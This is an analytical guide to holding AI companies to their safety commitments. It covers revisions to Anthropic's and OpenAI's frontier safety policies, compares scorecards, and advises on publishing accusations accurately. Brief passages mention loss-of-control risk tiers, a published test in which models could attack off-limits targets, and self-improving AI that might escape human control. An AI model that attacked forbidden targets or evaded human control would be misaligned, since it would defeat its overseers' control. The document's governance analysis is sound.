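Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped it satisfy the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. Version 3.0 omits that sentence, but Anthropic is still a signatory to the commitments. It promised in them not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, with no exception for what rivals do. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes how it would explain a decision to go ahead even if the industry's systems, including its own, posed a high level of risk.

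The two are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic has a defence. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, which Anthropic did. People disagree about whether that freedom extends to the promise not to deploy. The better view is that it doesn't, since otherwise the agreement's strongest clause would bind nobody. Anthropic would break the promise only by going ahead with a model whose risk it judged intolerable, and the rewrite alone doesn't show that it has done so.

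A fair critic could write: "In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, before anything had required it to pause. The withdrawal broke no rule in its own policy, and Anthropic also took on new reporting duties. The promise it made in Seoul still stands." If the critic called this a broken promise, Anthropic could reply that it had the power to amend its policy. The company's explanation comes close to calling the change a routine update, but that description leaves out the main change, which is the withdrawal of the commitment to pause.

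### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025

OpenAI made two comparable changes ten months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Under that framework, OpenAI could not release a model still rated High in any category after safeguards. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list.

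OpenAI's models were already fairly close to the trigger, since in February 2025 it had rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, one level below High. OpenAI announced the change openly, explaining that it wanted the framework to cover severe harms that are sudden or irreversible and would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. This reasoning has some merit, because political manipulation usually builds up gradually and a company can respond while it is happening. But the change weakened the duty, because the old rule could stop a release, while the usage rules only restrict what customers do afterwards.

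OpenAI's 2026 Governance Framework, which has to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, covers manipulation again but sets no tiers for it. A critic should therefore write that OpenAI "no longer has a published level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model", and not claim that it ignores the risk.

The second change lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

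This resembles Anthropic's old escape clause but is stricter as written. The public acknowledgement is useful because a critic could ask OpenAI to produce it if safeguards weakened after a rival's release. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's system is high-risk and whether the extra danger is meaningful. OpenAI also signed in Seoul, so any adjustment would raise the same question about the promise not to deploy.

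### Revisions since then

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since February, and one revision clearly strengthened it. Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, authorises the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.0 required such a review only in narrow circumstances. The trust must also now approve the choice of reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. No trigger forced this change, and it took some control away from management.

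This is a modest improvement. According to Anthropic's summary, the trust may "request" a review, which leaves open whether management could refuse. A critic who reported the rewrite in February should also report this change, with about the same care, for example by writing, "Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers."

Smaller edits need the same attention. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that AI doubling the rate of progress meant progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It called this a clarification, which readers had asked for, but it chose the level that is probably harder to reach, since progress also depends on computing power. Several duties start only at that level. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which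 doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down. The marked-up copy should show the direction, and a critic should also check how Anthropic rated the next model it tested against the new wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is stricter than version 3.0 in one way and looser in another. Anthropic now promises to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, which makes it harder to leave things out unnoticed. But while version 3.0 required a report to cover all the models on public release when it appeared, a report may now be up to 30 days out of date, so it could omit a model released in that time. Allowing 30 days is reasonable for a long report, so this looks like a routine change.

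OpenAI's next revision will be harder to judge. OpenAI had not finished it by the time Astra might have reached Critical, so it can write any new standard for Critical models knowing which safeguards Astra already has. But the April 2025 version contained no detailed Critical standard, so almost any specific requirement would strengthen it. The critic should compare the new standard with what OpenAI had already done for Astra by 1 September. If the two match exactly, OpenAI has probably just written its current practice into the standard.

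### Learning or retreat

A company that changes a rule because it has learned something should be able to point to evidence that would have convinced it even if the old rule had been easy to keep. The new rule should still protect against the same danger. Two older changes by Anthropic show how difficult this can be to judge.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Doubling a deadline after missing it deserves some suspicion, but this change mostly reflected what the company had learned from running the tests. Anthropic itself reported the lapse, the delay was trivial, and a hurried test can miss what a model is able to do. Still, a four-month interval would have been long enough to avoid the delay.

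The change of 14 May 2025 is more troubling, because Anthropic relaxed a standard just before it had to meet it. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with regular access to the systems that hold them. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that theft by a few employees contributed little to the danger, because the main worry was large numbers of people tricking an unprotected model. Karnofsky has since written that protection against such insiders would have been "an unrealistic goal" in the time available.

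Both explanations may be true. If the first were the whole story, though, Anthropic could have made the change months before it had to meet the requirement, when nobody would have wondered about the timing. On the public evidence, this was a limited retreat, which Anthropic recorded in its change log. A fair report would say, "Anthropic relaxed a security requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it, and said the requirement had been stricter than the risk justified." Readers can then decide how much they believe the reason.

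## Comparing companies with a scorecard

With a scorecard, an observer asks the same questions about every company. Each question is an indicator, and the answer is a yes, a no or a grade. Studying one company at a time can show that Anthropic relaxed a security requirement, but not whether its rivals had one. It also tends to make the most open companies look worst, because they publish the material in which critics find faults.

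### From commitments to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is a good model to copy. In it, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight pledges they had made to the White House.

The first step is to choose the commitments. All 16 companies had signed essentially the same pledges, so none could object that it was being scored on another company's promises. But shared pledges can suit some companies badly. For example, the pledge to protect model weights means little for a company that hardly develops models.

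The scorer then turns each commitment into indicators. Wang and colleagues used 30, three of which covered the security of model weights: whether the company described its security practices for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. Those indicators are fairly easy to assess, but vague pledges such as "protect children" are much harder. For these, Wang and colleagues gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

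The scorer should next set a rule about evidence and a cut-off date, before looking at any company. Wang and colleagues accepted only public evidence, and where an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship at the end of 2024. Their scores therefore cover only the conduct that companies had disclosed as of 2024, and quoting them as a verdict on a company today misuses them.

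More than one person should do the scoring. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 answers and settled on a score for each. They published a source and a justification for every answer, so readers can check them.

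Before publication, each company should get its own draft scores and a couple of weeks to reply, since it may know of a document the scorers missed. If the two sides still disagree, the scorers can publish the reply next to the score. Anthropic has made scoring easier by keeping a web page that matches its voluntary commitments to the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues praise the page but don't treat it as proof that Anthropic kept its word.

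The scorer then adds up the results. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only one indicator out of 30, and the scorers at first disagreed on a quarter of their answers, so the lead is weak evidence that OpenAI did better. The much larger gap between either company and Apple is stronger evidence of a difference.

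The companies' average score was 52 per cent in the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in October 2025, and 53 per cent in another version. They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But Palantir has full marks for security in one set of detailed scores, which would raise that average to 23 per cent. Palantir's score may also explain most of the difference between the two overall averages.

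The best result, 92 per cent for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, is high partly because the scorers treated companies that didn't make models producing sound or images, half of the total, as having met the pledge. A company with 13 of the 30 points, four of them awarded in this way, would score 43 per cent. Without those four indicators, it would score 9 out of 26, or 35 per cent. Leaving out indicators that don't apply is usually better, though it means that companies are scored on different sets of indicators.

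### Scoring the written rule

A company can fully keep a weak promise, so SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the promises rather than whether companies kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are sorted into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

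One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0 per cent, one that covers it in little detail gets 25, and an exemplary one gets 100. The scorers gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

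Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. These scores date from December 2025 and cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so they don't reflect the company's withdrawal of its commitment to pause. SaferAI has updated its ratings since then.

The most useful number in the study by Stelling and colleagues is 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best current practice on every criterion. That is three times the median. This is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments unrealistic, since other AI companies have already published them. The answer is weaker if those companies didn't keep their promises, or if the promises don't work well together.

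The same calculation for each group of criteria helps to show whether companies are unwilling to do something or don't know how. For governance, the best practices add up to 75 per cent, but the median company scores 20 per cent. Other industries have had risk officers and audit committees for decades, and most AI companies haven't promised them. For risk analysis, the best practices reach only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they complain about governance than about risk analysis.

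SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent. The study discloses this and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's scores were generous. Anyone who cites G42's rank should mention the connection.

### Asking experts for a grade

A scorecard can also rely on expert judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into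 an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the domain about controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Readers can't tell this from an overall C+, so a critic should quote the domain grades too.

Quoting the scores is also better than quoting the letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but OpenAI scored 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. One passage of the Index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-.

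Experts can weigh evidence that yes-or-no questions would miss, such as whether a company's research is good. But readers can't easily check the grading. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether seven reviewers agreed on a C or split between B and D. The reviewers also chose how much each indicator should count. According to the Index, they explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on it. A scorecard is supposed to prevent such uneven treatment, though Anthropic still had the best grade in that domain.

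### Reading the three together

The table gives results for every company in the Index and for four others that appear in both earlier studies. A dash means the scorers didn't cover the company.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: disclosed conduct, 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: written framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: expert grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
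| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |

The columns separately measure what a company disclosed about keeping its pledges, how good its written rule is, and what experts think of its safety work overall. Wang and colleagues asked for a minimum step, whereas SaferAI compared the companies with a standard it calls aspirational, so OpenAI's lower score from SaferAI (33 per cent, against 83 from Wang and colleagues) doesn't mean that it got worse.

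Differences in rank are more informative. Google was close behind the leaders on disclosure but slightly behind Meta on its written framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta committed to more detailed monitoring after release. The experts put Google well ahead of Meta because they also considered research, testing and the companies' record. These rankings can all be correct because they measure different things, but none of them supports the claim that Google "ranks behind Meta on safety".

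The three aren't fully independent, either. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. If both rate a framework as weak, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be.

Comparisons over time need the same care. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a score of 2.64. A year later Anthropic scored 2.66, even though reviewers sharply criticised its retreat from pausing. It may have improved elsewhere, or the panel may have been more lenient. The institute has also added indicators and a reviewer since its previous edition, so the 0.02 difference is not meaningful.

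A larger change in score can also mislead. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of disclosure, fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new indicators and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. To find out whether companies had become more secretive, one would have to compare only the companies in both editions, using only the indicators common to both.

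### How the weights can reverse a ranking

When scorers give every indicator one point, a commitment with six indicators counts three times as much as one with two. Whoever split the commitments into indicators has therefore chosen the weights, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose Larch and a rival, Alder, have made the same three promises. The scorer has written six indicators for public reporting, because reports have many parts that are easy to check, but only two each for security and outside testing. All the numbers are invented.

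| Commitment | Indicators | Larch meets | Alder meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) |
| Security of weights | 2 | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| Outside testing | 2 | 1 (50%) | 2 (100%) |
| **Each indicator counts equally** | 10 | **70%** | **60%** |
| **Each commitment counts equally** | – | **50%** | **78%** |

Larch wins by 7 points to 6 if each indicator counts equally, but Alder wins easily if the scorer counts each commitment equally by averaging the three percentages in each column. The result changes because reporting makes up 60 per cent of the total under the first method and a third under the second.

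The same reversal happens with real companies. In the scores by Wang and colleagues, Google meets 23 of the 30 indicators and Microsoft meets 22. Google meets one more of the seven indicators for public reporting. Microsoft meets one more of the three for security, and one more of the two for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Averaging the scores for the eight commitments instead puts Microsoft ahead, with 74 per cent to Google's 72. OpenAI is first under both methods, with 83 and 85 per cent.

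Giving every commitment equal weight is still a value judgment, because it treats a pledge to support research into society's greatest challenges as being as important as a pledge to keep dangerous models from being stolen. No set of weights is correct, since weights depend on what the scorer thinks matters. A scorer can choose them before seeing the results, explain them, and then try a few reasonable alternatives. If two companies swap places when the weights change, it is most honest to report a tie.

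### Three objections to scorecards

Companies most often object that scorers treat silence as failure. A company may protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, since describing the defences could help a thief. The 17 per cent average for security therefore shows that companies disclosed little about how they protect their weights, not that they protected them badly. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security would be unwise, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

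The experts on the Index's panel had the same difficulty judging whistleblowing. Some found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three got an F for governance.

A scorer should count missing evidence as a no only if keeping the promise would have left a public trace. Keeping a security promise usually leaves none, so the scorer should write "no public evidence" and report a range. Suppose Larch clearly meets 15 of 30 indicators and clearly fails 5, and there is no evidence on the other 10. Its score is then between 50 and 83 per cent. A company can narrow its range by disclosing more.

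The second objection, which comes more often from critics of the industry, is that scorecards reward companies for what they publish more than for what they do. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 per cent, one of the highest marks, for its written commitments to disclose risks, but they also note that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They credited good steps regardless of what else a company did, which kept the scoring consistent but produced some odd results.

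This is a serious weakness, and better questions will only partly fix it. The Future of Life Institute includes a domain on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and reported incidents, but it admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A scorer can at least keep separate columns for what a company promised and what it is known to have done, without adding them together. xAI would then get a good mark for promising to disclose and a bad one for Grok 4, which is more useful to readers than an average of the two.

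Finally, companies can do just enough to satisfy a scorecard's criteria. A year after the White House pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, as promised. But the programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important flaws in a chatbot. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies, said that even such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment". A scorer who checks only whether a programme exists will give the company full marks.

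Writing a framework to score well can still do some good. If a large developer adds a firm deadline to its frontier AI framework to gain a few points, SB 53 obliges it to meet that deadline. A company whose models are too small for the law to cover has no such obligation under it, so strong wording carries less risk. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may have good practices others could learn from, or may face less pressure to do what they wrote.

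Changing the questions every year would make a scorecard harder to game, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable. A scorer could keep a fixed core of indicators and pick a few high-scoring promises each year to investigate in depth. If the scorer chooses them after the companies publish their frameworks, the companies can't know in advance which promises will be checked.

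## Telling the public about a gap

An investigation of a promise usually ends in a claim about a named company. The company's lawyers will check that claim for mistakes, and most other people will see only the headline, so both the headline and the full text have to be accurate.

A sound public statement quotes the promise with its version and date, gives the evidence, and explains how the evidence bears on the promise. It also includes the company's reply and states how confident the author is and what would settle the matter. This fits in about 200 words.

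### A short model notice

The notice below is about the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards. It uses the facts and the company's reply that Forlini reported on 14 September 2026. Anyone who published it would first have to repeat the search and change the date.

> **OpenAI has not published a loss-of-control tier for three models**
>
> OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 defines three risk tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI uses "where appropriate and practicable". In section 4, OpenAI writes that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. When we checked on 14 September 2026, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) gave no such tier. OpenAI did publish a relevant test on 1 September, in which models could attack off-limits targets. The framework does not clearly promise to publish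 tiers, so leaving them out does not by itself break it. But California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including loss of control, by the day of release. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. We are almost certain that the cards contain no tier, but unsure whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI could settle the question by showing where it summarised its assessment of loss of control for each model by the day of release.

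The notice includes two facts that help OpenAI: the test of 1 September and the lack of a clear promise to publish tiers. If the author left them out, OpenAI could point to them and make the whole notice look unreliable. Setting out the reasoning also lets a reader accept the facts and still disagree about the law.

The notice makes two kinds of claim, so the author gives a confidence level for each. A single phrase such as "we are fairly confident" would make the observation about the cards sound too weak and the legal point too strong. Percentages are clearer than words if the author can defend them, since people disagree widely about what probability "likely" means.

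The last sentence commits the author as well as OpenAI. If OpenAI points to the summaries, the author has to add a dated correction at the top of the notice.

#### Getting a useful reply

The author should send the company the exact claims, not just the topic, and give it enough time to check them. A few working days may be enough for a missing document, but a technical accusation needs longer. If the company doesn't answer, the notice should give both dates, as in "we wrote on 1 September and had received no reply by the 8th". Newspapers often write that a company "did not immediately respond", which leaves readers unable to tell whether it had twenty minutes or a week to reply.

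A specific question is also more likely to get a useful answer. If a critic asks OpenAI whether it complies with SB 53, the company can say it is confident that it does. It is much harder to give a general answer to "On which page did you summarise your assessment of loss of control for GPT-5.6?" A specific answer also carries more legal weight, because a false one could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

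### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The same dispute could produce three headlines, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "has not published" a loss-of-control tier for these models | Dated copies of the system cards and a search of the other places where OpenAI posts results | Supported |
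| OpenAI "appears not to comply" with the duty to summarise its assessments | All of the above, a reading of the law under which a summary was due, and a direct request for the page that OpenAI failed to meet | Not yet supported, because OpenAI's published reply was general and may not have answered that question |
| OpenAI "violated" SB 53 | A court ruling or an admission, or else internal evidence that OpenAI made no assessment or withheld the results, with no reasonable reading that excuses it | Not supported |

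Critics can sometimes use a strong verb without a court ruling. If Larch promises testers two weeks in its framework and confirms in writing that they got four days, "Larch broke its promise" is accurate. "Violated" is riskier when the rule is a statute, because the author is stating a legal conclusion that a judge might reject. Writing "in our view, this violated SB 53" is more honest, provided the author gives the facts behind that view so readers can check them.

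A sentence that looks neutral can contain a stronger claim. Forlini's headline attributes the accusation to the Midas Project, but the story says the allegations concern OpenAI's "failure to publish a required risk assessment". The dispute is over whether the law required OpenAI to publish more than it did, so writing "required" accepts the accuser's position. "Failed to", "admitted" and "refused" can have the same effect. "Lied" is stronger still, because it is a claim about what somebody believed.

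### Choosing a format

A notice can reach the public in several ways, and each suits a different audience.

| Format | Main audience | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tracker | Journalists, researchers and legislative staff | Days for each entry, which then stays available for years | Entries go out of date, or mix changes with breaches |
| Complaint to an attorney general | Officials who can demand documents | A day to send, but months or years before any visible result | Nobody outside learns whether anything happened |
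| News story | The general public, investors and the company's executives | Days | The headline claims more than the evidence shows |
| Technical analysis | Researchers, regulators and the company's own engineers | Weeks or months | Few people read it, and the facts may change before it appears |
| Open letter | Politicians and the general public | Weeks to organise, for a few days of attention | The wording becomes vague so that more people will sign |

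The Midas Project's Watchtower is a tracker, which Gallagher describes as a dashboard that records both changes to safety policies and violations of them, with a full analysis of each case. A tracker shows patterns that single stories miss, and it preserves the record after journalists have moved on. It must also distinguish changes from violations. Gallagher helpfully sorts her own cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. But the line under her headline reads that the companies "aren't following their own rules", and her main complaint about Anthropic is that it changed its rules. Someone who read only that line would think she was mainly accusing Anthropic of breaking them.

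A complaint makes most sense when the deciding evidence is inside the company, because an attorney general can obtain documents that a journalist can't. But the person who complains may never learn the outcome. After the Midas Project's accusation in February, a representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office could not confirm or deny an investigation. A critic can truthfully say that they have sent a complaint, but not that the company is "under investigation".

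Technical analysis is slow even when the company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face hack about six weeks after the events they covered. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on published documents, and the press reported it five days after the model's release.

These formats work best together. A group can publish its full analysis, add an entry to its tracker, give journalists the link, and send the same text to the attorney general. It should word its claim equally strongly everywhere, because the company will question any difference, such as "violated" in the complaint but "appears to have violated" in the analysis.

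### Fortune's revised story

Nolan's story on GPT-5.3-Codex, published on 10 February 2026, shows how much the order of facts matters. It reported the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The accusation depended on a disputed sentence in the company's Preparedness Framework. A note at the end of the story, dated the same day, lists three changes Fortune made after publication. Fortune moved OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law higher up, changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the accusation, and clarified that a passage in OpenAI's safety report was meant to explain wording the company considered ambiguous.

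None of the three changes withdraws the accusation, and the story still opens by saying that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. But the headline now begins with "OpenAI disputes", and the denial comes in the third paragraph. The third change is the most important for anyone judging the dispute, because readers can't weigh the two sides without knowing OpenAI's defence, which was that the framework's wording was unclear and that OpenAI had explained what the wording meant.

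Fortune didn't explain in its note why it made the changes, so writers shouldn't claim that OpenAI forced them or that the first version was false. Fortune did well to list the changes. Anyone who cites the story should use the revised text, and anyone who quoted the first version should check whether the quotation is still there.

Critics can learn from this to put the denial near the accusation from the start, which barely weakens a strong case. Fortune has not always done so. Its September story on the missing tiers didn't include OpenAI's answer until the seventh paragraph.

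The February story also says a violation could expose OpenAI to "millions of dollars in fines". Both Forlini and Gallagher put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, so a total in the millions would require more than one violation. A critic should quote the maximum per violation and say how many violations the evidence supports.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a three-sentence open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

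#### What the signatories argue

The statement is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories write that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

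Public documents support the charge about self-improvement well. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. The prospectus also said that Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. This evidence shows that Anthropic is promoting to investors something it calls dangerous, but it doesn't establish a breach, because the statement doesn't identify any promise not to do this.

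"Quietly weakened" is half right, because Anthropic announced its February rewrite openly but left the pause out of the announcement.

The charge about lobbying is the hardest to check, because the statement names no bill, date or proposed amendment. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken legislation in California and New York. The broader complaint has some independent support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But he found it stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill it was based on. To show that Anthropic's lobbying was "self-serving", a critic would need to compare the changes it asked for with its commercial interests.

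A well-supported point can become less accurate when people repeat it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, as saying that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improvement in public "but in private" boast about it to prospective investors. But the prospectus that critics quote is public. Tegmark may also have known of private conversations, but the quotation gives no evidence of any, and the contrast between two public documents was strong enough without them.

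#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. Its defence has to come from remarks it made on other occasions, none in reply to the statement.

In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also said it had always been open about the risks, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later, in a separate public argument, Dario Amodei acknowledged that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. He added that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. The Straits Times'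 *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't say where to set those limits.

Anthropic has an older and more general argument for building technology it considers dangerous. It believes that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. If that is right, it isn't hypocritical to warn about the technology while building it. The signatories' best reply is in a comment by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who described the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Any developer could use Anthropic's argument to justify going faster, and outsiders can't easily test whether it is true.

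#### What kind of criticism it is

The statement criticises Anthropic for taking risks, so it belongs under public expectation rather than broken promises or laws. Such criticism is legitimate and arguably the most important kind, since a company could keep every promise and still do something too dangerous. But the statement doesn't specify what a safe AI company would do differently. Mowshowitz had written in October that Anthropic could be the best available company and still not be good enough. Someone who agrees with him could sign the statement or refuse to, depending on what they take "safe" to mean.

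Dellinger (2026) argues in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that the organisers kept the text vague so that almost anyone could sign it. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly released models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but declined to sign because he found even this text too strong.

Dellinger also questions some of the signatories' motives. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development, fears that Anthropic will impose safety requirements on everyone else. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival, but left in 2025. These interests make the coalition's breadth less impressive, because some members want Anthropic to be more careful and others object to the rules it supports, but they don't make the statement false.

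Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project signed too. Future Watchtower entries about Anthropic should mention this, just as SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write one of the frameworks it scored.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Anthropic's share sale had gone ahead by then, raising more than $81 billion. This is weak evidence about whether the statement had any effect, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it.

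The letter would have been more useful if it had added a demand that people could check later. It could have said, "Anthropic tells investors that Claude speeds up the building of its successors. By 1 March 2027 it should publish the degree of automation at which it will stop, and name who outside the company will confirm that it has stopped." Verdon might not have signed that version, but Anthropic would have found that demand much harder to answer with a general defence of its safeguards.

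### Legal and practical hazards

#### Defamation

In American law, defamation generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Opinions are safer, but calling a false factual claim an opinion doesn't protect it. "In my opinion, Larch hid the test results" still claims that Larch hid them. The best protection is to make sure the facts are true, set them out, and label the conclusion as the author's own.

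Under American law, a company that courts treat as a public figure must also prove actual malice, which means that the author knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth. A large AI company in a public controversy would probably count as a public figure. Notes showing what the author checked and when the company had a chance to reply are therefore useful evidence in court. Attributing an accusation to somebody else may not protect the author, because a person who repeats a defamatory claim can also be liable.

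Authors have less legal protection in some other countries. In England, the defendant normally has to prove that the statement was true, although a company that sues must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. People who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest also have a defence. A group that publishes online can face a claim outside its own country, so it should take legal advice before it accuses a company of breaking the law.

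Some companies sue without expecting to win, because defending the case can exhaust a small organisation's money. Anti-SLAPP laws (short for "strategic lawsuits against public participation") let a court end a weak case of this kind early. In California, once the defendant shows that the suit is about speech on a public issue, the company must show that it would probably win. Most demands for evidence stop while the court decides, and a defendant who succeeds can recover legal fees. Many other American states have similar laws of varying strength, but there is no general federal one.

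#### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

An anti-SLAPP law may not help someone who hasn't been sued. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for material including his private messages about SB 53. Johnston said the Midas Project had received a similarly broad demand.

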